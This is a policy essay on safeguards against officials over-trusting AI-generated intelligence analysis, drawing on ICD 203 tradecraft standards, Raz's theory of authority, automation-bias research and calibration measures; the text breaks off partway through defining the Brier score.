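# Measures to keep AI analysis from carrying more authority than it deserves

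## AI analysis in government and the standards for intelligence analysis

An intelligence assessment is a judgement that government analysts write for officials who have to act on it, such as whether a neighbouring state is preparing an invasion or whether a foreign government will survive the year. Intelligence agencies now use AI systems to help produce these judgements. The CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used it to generate an entire report. No humans were involved, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). "AI analysis" means any such judgement, with its supporting argument, that an AI system produced wholly or in part.

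An AI analysis has unwarranted authority when people give it more weight than is justified by its reliability on the question and its independence from their own view. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note from the US National Intelligence University, Pfaff (2026) warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative and that analysts may overweight them. Officials who read the finished product can make the same mistake, especially when it confirms what they already think. The United States already has official rules on how human analysts must reason and express their judgements, and these are the obvious starting point for deciding what to require of AI.

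### From analyst to decision-maker

*AI and Expertise*, an article by a US counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, defines intelligence as decision-makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. Policymakers cannot sit in on another country's cabinet meetings or inspect its missile sites, so someone else has to look and then explain what the findings mean. Policymakers can therefore rarely check an assessment against the evidence, and have to rely on signs of quality in the text and on trust in the people behind it. US agencies explain the findings but do not recommend policy.

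An assessment mixes information, assumptions and judgements. In a hypothetical assessment, analysts judge that Country A will probably not attack Country B before the spring. Their information is an intercepted order to move fuel, and their assumption is that A's generals will not fight in deep snow. If the assumption is false, the judgement may not hold, however reliable the intercept is.

*The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, describes how an intelligence assessment is produced and delivered. The report draws on workshops held with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in Washington and Canberra. Analysts first triage new reporting by asking whether each item supports the existing view of a subject, might change it, or is merely interesting. When something changes the view, they outline a new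 product, settle its central argument and evidence, and draft it. Colleagues in other teams and agencies then "coordinate" on the draft, which means checking that it accurately reflects their own units' conclusions, because the finished text represents the position of an agency or the whole intelligence community, not that of its author. Supervisors and editors review it, sometimes in several layers. The decision-maker receives it through a secure website or from a briefer, an officer who supports one senior official over a long period. The official's questions feed into the next round of work.

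AI can be used at almost any point on this route. At the search stage, a model can sift thousands of reports and pass on a few dozen, or summarise them all on a page. Some practitioners at the SCSP workshops did not want the filter to be too precise, because analysts build expertise partly by reading material that turns out to be only loosely relevant. If the filter drops an important report, the reviewers and the briefer will probably never learn that it existed. At the drafting stage, a model can propose an outline, write the text or compare it with the agency's standards.

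Analysts can also ask models for forecasts, such as the probability of a coup or the ten most likely causes of unrest in a country. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found that no AI system could yet predict geopolitical flashpoints reliably and consistently. Such events are rare, which leaves little data to learn from, and they often depend on one person's impulse. Balakrishnan and colleagues saw more promise in using AI to track indicators of conflict and to lay out possible outcomes just after a shock, and they wanted analysts to treat a model's output as one data point among several. Models have improved a great deal since that finding in April 2025, so it is a poor guide to what forecasting systems can do now.

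Officials depart furthest from the traditional process when they put a question directly to a chatbot, because no analyst, coordinating colleague or reviewer examines the answer before they make a decision.

### What agencies use now and what they plan

There is little public evidence of how government agencies use AI in analysis. Most of it comes from officials' speeches, which tend not to separate what an agency has done from what it hopes to do.

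The clearest example of a deployed tool is ChatDIA, a chatbot at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which produces intelligence for the US military. ChatDIA went into limited use in autumn 2025 and expanded that December, according to Breaking Defense's *DIA centralizes AI efforts with Digital Modernization Accelerator*. It was the first generative AI chatbot on the network that carries top-secret intelligence. In a speech covered by Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had produced its first AI-generated report. The article doesn't identify the report's subject or readers, and it shows that the agency has produced one such report but not that it does so routinely.

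The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite imagery and maps, circulates machine-made products so often that it created a standard label stating that no human hands have touched the product, as Breaking Defense reported in *'No human hands'*. Labeling an image analysis, however, is simpler than labeling an argument about a foreign leader's intentions. The label also gives only the product's origin, so a commander has to guess how far to trust it.

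AI use is much wider outside the intelligence agencies. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, as Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, described staff using it to write reports for legislators. Many officials can now get an AI analysis without going through an analyst, though the user count doesn't measure how many ask the system for judgements about the world rather than help with an email.

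Much of the rest is still at the planning stage. Ellis expects the CIA's analytic platforms to include AI "coworkers", within two years according to Semafor, that will help draft key judgements, edit them and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. Within a decade, he expects officers to manage teams of AI agents, systems that carry out several steps of a task on their own. DIA also wants agents. In August 2026 it was partway through a 90-day effort to build its first agency-wide AI platform, and its chief AI officer acknowledged that how agents should interact with one another still needed work, according to *Maj. Gen. Robert Kinney on DIA's AI Sprint, MCP Adoption* (Edwards, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, has used AI of various kinds for decades, but the head of its cybersecurity directorate described newer triage tools as something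 the agency was "looking at", according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026). NSA's deputy director insisted that the aim was to help analysts, not replace them, according to GovCIO's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*.

In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum to accelerate the use of advanced AI across the military and the intelligence agencies, as GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports. According to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, it gave them 120 days to review and update their procurement processes so that they could bring in new models quickly, and it rescinded the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum. But CIA analysts are still experimenting with how to evaluate, validate and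 cite AI-enabled insights, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, which lists how much confidence should accompany those insights among the open questions.

### How a language model produces an analysis

The systems are mostly large language models. A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Its developers first train it to predict a very large body of existing text, then to give answers that people or automated graders rate highly. When an analyst asks a question, the software assembles one long text from the agency's standing instructions, the question, and seemingly relevant documents that a search tool has found in the files. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and SCSP notes that it makes the model less likely to fill a gap from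 statistical patterns alone. The model then produces a word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Current systems often write out long intermediate reasoning and run more searches along the way, but they produce that reasoning in the same way. The answer can change if someone rewords the instructions or if the search returns different documents. It can also change if the analyst runs the same question again, because the software usually picks among the likely words partly at random.

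A language model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one. Suppose a model has written "The brigade will reach the border in" and gives "March" a probability of 0.55 and "April" 0.30 as the next word. If it picks "March", the reader sees the same statement the model would have written had an intercepted order named the month. The reader does not see the 0.55, and showing it would mislead, because it measures how well the word fits the text so far, not the chance that the brigade arrives in March. When the documents do not contain the answer, the model can still finish the sentence, and may do so with a plausible invention, which specialists call a hallucination. Newer models invent less than those of 2024, when SCSP warned that such errors could misguide important assessments, but their mistakes are just as well written. Human writers who don't know their subject often reveal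 it through vagueness or thin sourcing. A reader who relies on those cues will miss a model's errors, and will also miss cases where the model has faithfully summarised a false document.

### The Iraq estimate and ICD 203

Intelligence agencies were making confident claims on weak evidence long before language models existed. In October 2002 the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative form of joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programmes. Senators had asked for it ahead of a vote on authorising war, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. In its key judgements, the agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion of 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in July 2004 that most of the key judgements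 were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reporting. The claim about mobile biological laboratories, for example, was based largely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who was handled by German intelligence. The State Department's intelligence bureau had dissented on the nuclear programme, but the unclassified public version left out many of the caveats.

Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act in December 2004, mainly in response to the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. The intelligence failure over Iraq strengthened the case for the act's provisions on analysis. The act created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the agencies and required the director's office (ODNI) to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is timely, objective, independent of politics, drawn from all available sources and properly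 reasoned. ODNI turned those requirements into Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) in 2007. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015). A technical amendment in December 2022 strengthened the office that hears analysts' complaints, and a later amendment requires annual training in the standards.

The directive sets five analytic standards. Analysts must be objective, which includes examining their own assumptions and considering contrary information. They must not shape a judgement to suit a policy or an audience. They must deliver it in time for someone to act on it, and base it on all the relevant intelligence available. The fifth standard is to follow nine rules of tradecraft, the working methods of the profession:

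1. Describe how good the sources, data and methods are, including their age, possible bias and the risk of deception.
2. Explain how uncertain the main judgements are and why, with likelihood terms from a fixed scale.
3. Keep information separate from assumptions and judgements.
4. Assess plausible alternative explanations and outcomes.
5. Address what matters to the reader, including the implications.
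6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first, and acknowledge significant evidence on the other side.
7. Explain whether a judgement repeats or changes earlier ones, and draw attention to significant differences between agencies.
8. Make the most accurate judgements possible, and do not avoid hard ones for fear of being wrong.
9. Use maps, charts and images where they convey the point better than text.

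The agencies and ODNI enforce the standards themselves, and the directive sets no penalty for an assessment that falls short. The head of each agency must ensure that its products meet the standards, run a programme to evaluate them, and report on it every year to a deputy director at ODNI. That deputy oversees a community-wide review, whose findings go to Congress. ODNI says it evaluates hundreds of finished products from all the agencies. An analyst who suspects bias or political pressure can go to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, an independent official who can counsel, arbitrate and open inquiries. Analysts at other agencies must normally try their own agency's procedures first.

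ICD 203, which sets the standards for intelligence analysis, does not mention AI. A separate directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, covers how the intelligence community governs and manages AI. A CIA assessment drafted by a model must still meet ICD 203. But the standards apply only to the analytic products of intelligence agencies, so they do not cover an official elsewhere in government who consults a chatbot. Pfaff argues that even inside the agencies, current frameworks do not establish how to validate a machine-sourced judgement or audit AI's influence on an analysis. Her recommendations include disclosing the prompts, using several models, protecting devil's advocacy and keeping audit logs.

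Those proposals overlap with four measures that agencies could apply to an AI analysis before anyone acts on it. The first is to state likelihood and confidence separately, where likelihood is the probability that a judgement is true and confidence is how well founded the judgement is. The second is to show where models disagree by putting the same question to several AI systems and reporting how their answers differ. The third is adversarial review, in which a person, a team or another AI system is assigned to argue against the conclusion. The fourth is to keep an input record of the model, instructions, documents, runs and edits behind the analysis, so that someone else can check it later. Decision-makers could also write down their own judgement before they see the AI's.

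## When deference to AI analysis is unwarranted

Deferring to an AI analysis can be reasonable. If a system answers a certain type of question correctly more often than officials do, its analysis should change their minds. Measures against unwarranted authority therefore need a standard for how much weight an analysis deserves. Without one, a measure that made officials ignore AI would look like a success.

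### Raz's test and three conditions

A good starting point is the theory of political authority that the legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed from the 1970s onward and revised in 2006 in *The Problem of Authority*. Its central test, the normal justification thesis, is that you should follow an authority if doing so helps you act better on the reasons you already have than working things out for yourself would. For example, a captain entering an unfamiliar harbour wants to keep her ship off the rocks. If ships get in safely more often under the pilot's orders than when captains rely on a chart, she has good reason to obey the pilot.

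Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, stresses that Raz's theory covers practical authority, the right to tell people what to do, and not authority over what to believe. An intelligence assessment gives no orders, but a similar test applies to belief, namely whether the reader would judge more accurately by giving the analysis this much weight than by giving it less. This version also avoids a well-known criticism. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that Raz's test supplies "reasons of the wrong kind" for authority. A financial adviser's record may give you every reason to do as she suggests, but it doesn't give her a right to your obedience. The objection doesn't apply to belief, because a good record is the right kind of reason to believe someone.

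Deference to an AI analysis is warranted only under three conditions. The first is that the system is reliable on the kind of question being asked. A system that predicts coups less accurately than the reader can't improve the reader's judgement about a coup, even if it summarises trade statistics well.

The second condition is that the reader has evidence of that reliability. Raz wrote in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable", since people who can't tell which source deserves their deference will pick the right one only by luck. Kirby points out that other parts of Raz's work conflict with this requirement, so scholars can dispute it as a reading of Raz. Officials have a practical reason to accept it, because they cannot act on reliability they know nothing about. Raz also ties the amount of inquiry needed to the importance of the matter. A desk officer who wants background on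 a port needs less evidence than a minister deciding whether to mobilise. The minister doesn't have to test the system herself if someone she has reason to rely on has done so.

The third is that the output is independent of the reader's prior view. Raz has a related requirement that an authority's directives come from its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people under it. Kirby calls this the dependence condition. A system that only repeats the reader's opinion fails this condition because it hasn't weighed those reasons.

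An AI system's agreement is weaker evidence when the system may be echoing the user's own view. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Country A will attack Country B, and she asks an AI system whether it will. If the system answers "yes" in 80 percent of cases where an attack is coming and in 20 percent of cases where it isn't, a "yes" is four times as likely if an attack is coming as if it isn't. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes it as a measure of the strength of evidence. A factor of four should raise her estimate from 60 percent to about 86 percent. But if the system has picked up her view from the wording of her question and answers "yes" 95 percent of the time whatever the facts, the factor is 1 and her estimate should stay at 60 percent. Many real cases will lie in between.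 If the system echoes her half the time and works properly the other half, the factor is about 1.5, which raises her estimate to about 69 percent.

Even when a system meets all three conditions, there is a question of how far to defer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, examines the view that users should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a proven system, which he calls AI preemptionism. The argument for it rests on track record: if the system reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own weaker judgement will drag accuracy down. Lange rejects this and treats the output as one strong reason among the user's others. His users defer by default, but hold back in four situations:

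- the question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

A simple calculation supports Lange. Suppose a system answers 90 percent of yes/no questions correctly, an official answers 70 percent correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If she always adopts the system's answer, she will be right 90 percent of the time. If she also forms her own view, she can see which answers are less reliable, because the system is right about 95 percent of the time when they agree but only 79 percent when they disagree. She should still side with the system unless she has special information, but she can have someone re-examine the third of the questions on which they disagree.

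### Automation bias, trust and error

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines automation bias as people's tendency to rely on AI decision aids more than the aids' reliability justifies. This tendency is only one cause of unwarranted authority. A minister may also overweight an analysis because it supports a policy she has already announced, or because nobody on her staff dares to contradict it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, where people act on bad advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. An AI filter that drops an important intelligence report can cause an error of omission.

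People can rely on an AI system without trusting it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. An official who distrusts chatbots may still paste an answer into a briefing because the meeting starts in ten minutes. Surveys that ask officials whether they trust AI are therefore a weak guide to how much they rely on it.

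Deference to an AI analysis can be warranted even when the analysis turns out to be wrong. If events that a well-tested system rates as 80 percent likely happen four times in five, an official who prepared for one that didn't happen still acted sensibly. A reader can also give far too much weight to an answer that turns out to be right. Experiments usually measure over-reliance, meaning the acceptance of wrong answers, because researchers can observe it, and it is a useful but imperfect proxy for unwarranted authority.

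### Mechanical objectivity

A machine's answer appeals to people partly because it seems to come from nobody in particular. The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison used the term "mechanical objectivity" for the ideal of replacing a person's discretion with a fixed routine. Under that ideal, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, people trust procedures instead of individual scientists.

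The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) that officials and experts adopt impersonal rules when others distrust them. His main example is cost-benefit analysis, which the US Army Corps of Engineers developed to justify dams and canals. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could begin. People accepted the figures largely because they believed the figures came from rules rather than from the engineers' preferences.

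The Army Corps of Engineers and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build a dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on whether the dam would bring more benefit through irrigation or through flood control. The agencies calculated benefits differently and got contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Both agencies had followed a procedure, but the answer depended on which procedure someone had chosen.

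An AI analysis can look as impersonal as the Corps's analyses, with less to support it. Outsiders could attack the Corps's methods. Railroads and electricity companies sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the engineers explain their sampling and their assumptions about interest rates. A language model has no comparable rulebook, and its text doesn't show who wrote its instructions or supplied the files it searched. Porter remarks that accountants' routines conceal "many surreptitious acts of judgment", which also describes a prompt fairly well. He also argues that rules appeal most to professions too weak to defend their own discretion. If that holds for AI, officials under attack will be the quickest to say that "the system" reached the conclusion, though this extrapolates from the history of dams and accounting.

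A name can make AI seem more authoritative. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). He had told the UN General Assembly that the old name made the technology seem "fake" (Lee 2026, *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'*). By October a State Department cable had extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles (DiMolfetta and Heckman 2026, *State Department orders staff to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The word normally refers to a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Applying it to every chatbot in government doesn't help a reader judge how well any of them predicts coups. It isn't yet clear whether the change affects how officials treat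 AI analysis, but Horowitz and Kahn found that people responded to whether a decision aid was described as having high or low competence.

### Three test cases

Deference can be unwarranted even when the system is accurate. Suppose a minister relies on a system that gets 90 percent of its coup warnings right, but she has never seen that figure and trusts the system because it writes well. Her trust happens to match its reliability, so her judgements don't suffer. It is still unwarranted, because nothing she knows supports it and she would believe a bad system that wrote equally well. The harm comes when her department replaces the model, as agencies now often do, with one that is as fluent but less accurate. The problem is easy to fix while she still has the accurate system. Someone can show her its test results, and she can go on giving it the same weight.

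A system that is accurate only on easy questions fails the first condition, and its overall score can hide the failure. Suppose a system answers 98 percent of 900 easy test questions correctly and half of 100 hard ones, for an overall score of 93 percent. Officials below the minister tend to settle the easy questions themselves, so suppose 80 of every 100 that reach her are hard. The system will be right on about 60 percent of her questions. The 93 percent figure is evidence of reliability on a different kind of question from the ones she mostly faces. Deciding which questions count as the same kind is difficult, because a category as broad as "foreign policy" mixes easy and hard cases, while one as narrow as "border crises involving Country A in winter" may contain only two past examples.

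Suppose a leader's staff upload his own memo, which argues that sanctions will bring down a foreign government, and ask an AI system to assess it. The system returns a well-organised paper that reaches the same conclusion. If it reached that conclusion because of the memo, the paper should leave his confidence about where it was, even if he is right and the system has an excellent record on sanctions. The paper can still be useful for its structure or for a fact he had missed, but he can't count it as a second opinion. Leaders who look for confirmation make this problem worse.

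### Accuracy and discrimination

Experimenters can measure how well people use an AI's answers on yes/no questions with three numbers. Let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right, *r* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. People end up with the correct answer in two ways: they accept a right answer, or they reject a wrong one, which on a yes/no question leaves only the correct alternative. Their accuracy is therefore

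accuracy = *a·r* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

and their discrimination is *r* − *w*. Someone who accepts everything has a discrimination of 0, as does someone who accepts answers by tossing a coin. A perfect judge of the AI's answers scores 1.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical case, a ministry replaces an older AI system with a better one, and its officials come to accept nearly everything the new system produces.

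| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy (*a*) | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Acceptance of right answers (*r*) | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers (*w*) | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Officials' accuracy | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Officials' discrimination (*r* − *w*) | 0.40 | 0.10 |

With the newer system, the officials' accuracy rises by 13 percentage points, but their ability to tell good answers from bad falls by three quarters, to almost nothing. Their judgement used to add four points to what the AI would have scored alone, and now lowers it by three. They accept 85 errors in every 1,000 questions instead of 120, but only because the system makes fewer. An evaluation that reported only accuracy would miss the decline in their ability to judge the answers.

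The formulas need an answer key, which political questions often lack for years, and they treat acceptance as all or nothing, although an analyst may keep half of an AI draft and rewrite the rest. They also count an answer as accepted when the official already held that view, which shows agreement but not deference. Experimenters can measure deference better by recording people's answers before showing them the advice and then checking who changes them.

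### How much people defer

Psychologists have found that people sometimes avoid relying on algorithms and sometimes prefer their advice to that of other people. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced the term "algorithm aversion" in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it even when it outperformed human forecasters. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite pattern, "algorithm appreciation". People in their research followed numerical advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. National security professionals relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

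In the largest study in a national security setting, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify an aircraft, then could change their answer after receiving advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge leads to overconfidence. If the same pattern holds for officials, a short introductory course on AI could make them more likely to over-rely on it than no course at all.

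Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect those personnel to differ from anyone else. Their study is therefore weaker evidence about ministers, who ask questions with no clear answer and usually already have opinions.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 on 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but concede they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the cadets invited to take the survey completed it, so those who did may have differed from the public before their training.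 Still, the result counts against the idea that military culture makes officers defer to machines.

Neither of these experiments had participants converse with a language model, which is how most officials now encounter AI. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 participants from two universities a chatbot and inserted plausible errors into its answers. Participants solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip, and the researchers checked how many of the errors remained in the finished work. People who caught more errors read the task carefully at the start and edited what they pasted. Those who relied too heavily on the chatbot skipped the instructions, copied whole sections and kept returning to its text. Some of them hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about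 it, then accepted it anyway, which suggests that officials may not catch errors by asking follow-up questions.

That experiment probably overstates everyday reliance, because Liu and colleagues set time limits that made the chatbot necessary. They also tracked only the planted errors, so a participant who rejected everything would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore estimates something like *w* but not *r*.

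Researchers have also repeated the aversion experiments with language models in place of human participants. According to *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models asked directly for trust ratings scored human experts higher than algorithms, by about 16 points on average for larger models and 21 for smaller ones. Calling the algorithm an "expert algorithm" raised its rating, and calling it an "LLM agent" lowered it. These stated ratings don't show which advice a model would follow, but they matter to agencies that want AI agents to review one another's work, since a reviewing model's rating may depend partly on what the source is called.

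### The case that under-reliance now costs more

As models improve, a growing share of the answers that officials reject will be correct. Some critics of safeguards will conclude that the bigger danger is now officials who ignore good analysis. One precedent is the US cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew overrode it with their own judgement. They add that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which helps explain why international statements on military AI concentrate on automation bias.

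The available records probably also lean toward cases of over-reliance on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database and found that the number of over-reliance cases had grown as AI use spread. But a database of AI failures will rarely include a case where a minister ignored a correct warning from an AI, because the AI did nothing wrong.

The critics' case against human review is also stronger when a system is very accurate. Human review beats accepting every answer only if people reject more wrong answers than right ones. This means (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*) must be greater than *a*(1 − *r*), where *a* is the share of the system's answers that are right, and *w* and *r* are the shares of wrong and right answers that people accept. If a system is right 90 percent of the time and officials reject 5 percent of its right answers, they must catch more than 45 percent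 of its wrong ones for review to improve on accepting everything. If it is right 99 percent of the time and they reject one right answer in 200, they must catch about half of the wrong ones.

Whether deference is warranted depends on the system's accuracy on the questions officials actually ask. With the habits in the table above, credulous officials score 0.87 and more discriminating ones 0.78 when the system is 90 percent accurate. If accuracy drops to 50 percent, perhaps because an adversary has planted false documents or a crisis has broken out in a region the system handles badly, the credulous officials score 0.55 and the discriminating ones 0.70. The two groups score equally at 75 percent accuracy. An agency can find out whether a system is above that level at satellite image recognition, but usually not at predicting whether a particular leader will order an invasion. Rapid progress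 on other tasks doesn't establish how accurate the system is at such predictions.

The errors that remain in better systems may also be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. A leader's memo also doesn't become independent evidence when a more capable model analyzes it.

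The harm from each kind of mistake matters too. If an AI warning has a 90 percent chance of being right, officials should act on it unless acting on a false warning would do more than nine times as much harm as ignoring a true one. A pre-emptive strike might do that much harm, but putting air defences on alert almost certainly wouldn't, and in that case the critics are right that hesitation is the greater risk.

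The under-reliance objection is therefore strong wherever a system has a tested record on the question at hand, and much weaker for one-off political judgements. A warning label that makes officials reject more of a system's answers, right and wrong alike, will reduce over-reliance by lowering *w*, but it will also lower *r*. If the system is accurate, the right answers lost can easily outnumber the errors caught. Any trial of a safeguard therefore has to report both rates, because a fall in *w* alone doesn't show that the safeguard works.

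## Stating likelihood and confidence

The simplest of the four measures is to tell readers how uncertain an analysis is, so that they discount a weak judgement more than a strong one. Intelligence agencies already require this of human analysts, who must distinguish the likelihood of a judgement from their analytic confidence in it. That confidence depends on the judgement's sources, method and assumptions.

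The likelihood of an event is separate from how well founded the estimate of it is. Suppose analysts estimate a 75 percent chance that Country A's president will dismiss his defence minister this month, based only on one diplomat's account of a dinner. That estimate is weakly founded, and a second report could easily move it to 30 or 95 percent. The same analysts estimate a 3 percent chance that Country A will test a nuclear weapon this year. This estimate is well founded, because ten years of satellite images and inspectors' reports show that the country has no weapons-grade fuel, and one more report will hardly change it.

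Officials need to know both likelihood and confidence because the two call for different responses. Low confidence is a reason to wait and collect more information, if there is time. When confidence is high, waiting will probably add little, and officials have to decide based on the current likelihood.

### The American and British scales

The US and British governments both give their analysts a fixed list of likelihood terms, each tied to a range of probabilities. The US list is in ICD 203, and the British one, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

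| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
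| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The US and British scales for stating likelihood differ in places. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, which sounds much more alarming. A language model has learned from text that uses both scales, and from far more text that uses neither, so an agency that wants one of them has to specify it in the model's instructions.

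ODNI also forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks this rule, which matters because a hurried reader may remember "high" and "attack". The analyst should instead write "An attack is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgement." Analysts must also explain what causes the uncertainty, such as old information or a gap in coverage, and where appropriate identify developments that would raise or lower it.

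The directive doesn't define levels of confidence, but the British system has three Analytical Confidence Ratings (high, moderate and low). Analysts assign one after a standard evaluation of the information base, the rigour of the analysis, and the complexity and volatility of the subject. They then add a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it. According to the UK government, readers can use these ratings to judge how much weight an assessment deserves. Readers of an AI analysis need to make the same judgement.

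Stating the uncertainty in an AI analysis will lead readers to trust it proportionately only if four conditions hold. The stated probability has to match how often the system is right. Readers have to understand that probability, and they have to act on it by accepting strong judgements more readily than weak ones. The probability also has to stay attached to the judgement until both reach the person who decides.

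### Where a model's probability comes from

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure a language model's uncertainty. The first uses token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next word. Software can average these over a sentence, but some developers don't let customers see them.

The second is verbal self-report, asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct. The reply is more generated text, but it can be informative. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared the two methods on a puzzle in which an AI chooses pieces from a person's description. The model, GPT-4.1, chose correctly 53 percent of the time. Its token probabilities averaged 97 percent, while the probabilities it gave when asked averaged 55 percent. Neither measure distinguished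 right choices from wrong ones well. When a right choice and a wrong choice were picked at random, the right one had the higher figure only about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

The third method is repeated sampling, in which software puts the same question to the model many times and groups the answers by meaning. If 14 of 20 runs predict an attack before June, the analyst reports 70 percent. This takes more computation and measures how stable the answer is. Agreement among different models is a separate signal and has its own problems.

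None of these methods measures the quality of the sources. Suppose a hostile service forges an order to mobilise, and four reports in the agency's files repeat it. The model assigns high probabilities to the words "will mobilise", gives 95 percent when asked, and reaches the same answer in all 20 runs. All three figures describe how firmly the model arrives at an answer from the text it has, which here is false. Self-report can take some account of a source's record if the files describe it and the model considers it, but it can't reflect a doubt that nobody has written down.

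In the puzzle experiment, when Poelitz and colleagues added pieces that closely resembled the correct one, the models' error rate rose from 19 to 50 percent, but their stated uncertainty barely moved. The models often put their probability on a single wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones. Intelligence analysis differs from solving a puzzle, but models might make the same mistake there because deception also works by supplying a convincing look-alike. A person who knows the sources therefore has to write, or at least check, the confidence statement for an AI analysis.

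### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the statements turn out to be true. A well-calibrated system is right about 90 percent of the time when it assigns a probability of 90 percent, about 60 percent of the time when it assigns 60 percent, and so on.

The usual measure of a set of probabilities is the Brier score. For each judgement, take the stated probability *p*, subtract 1 if the judgement proved correct or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all *n* judgements:

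Brier score = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

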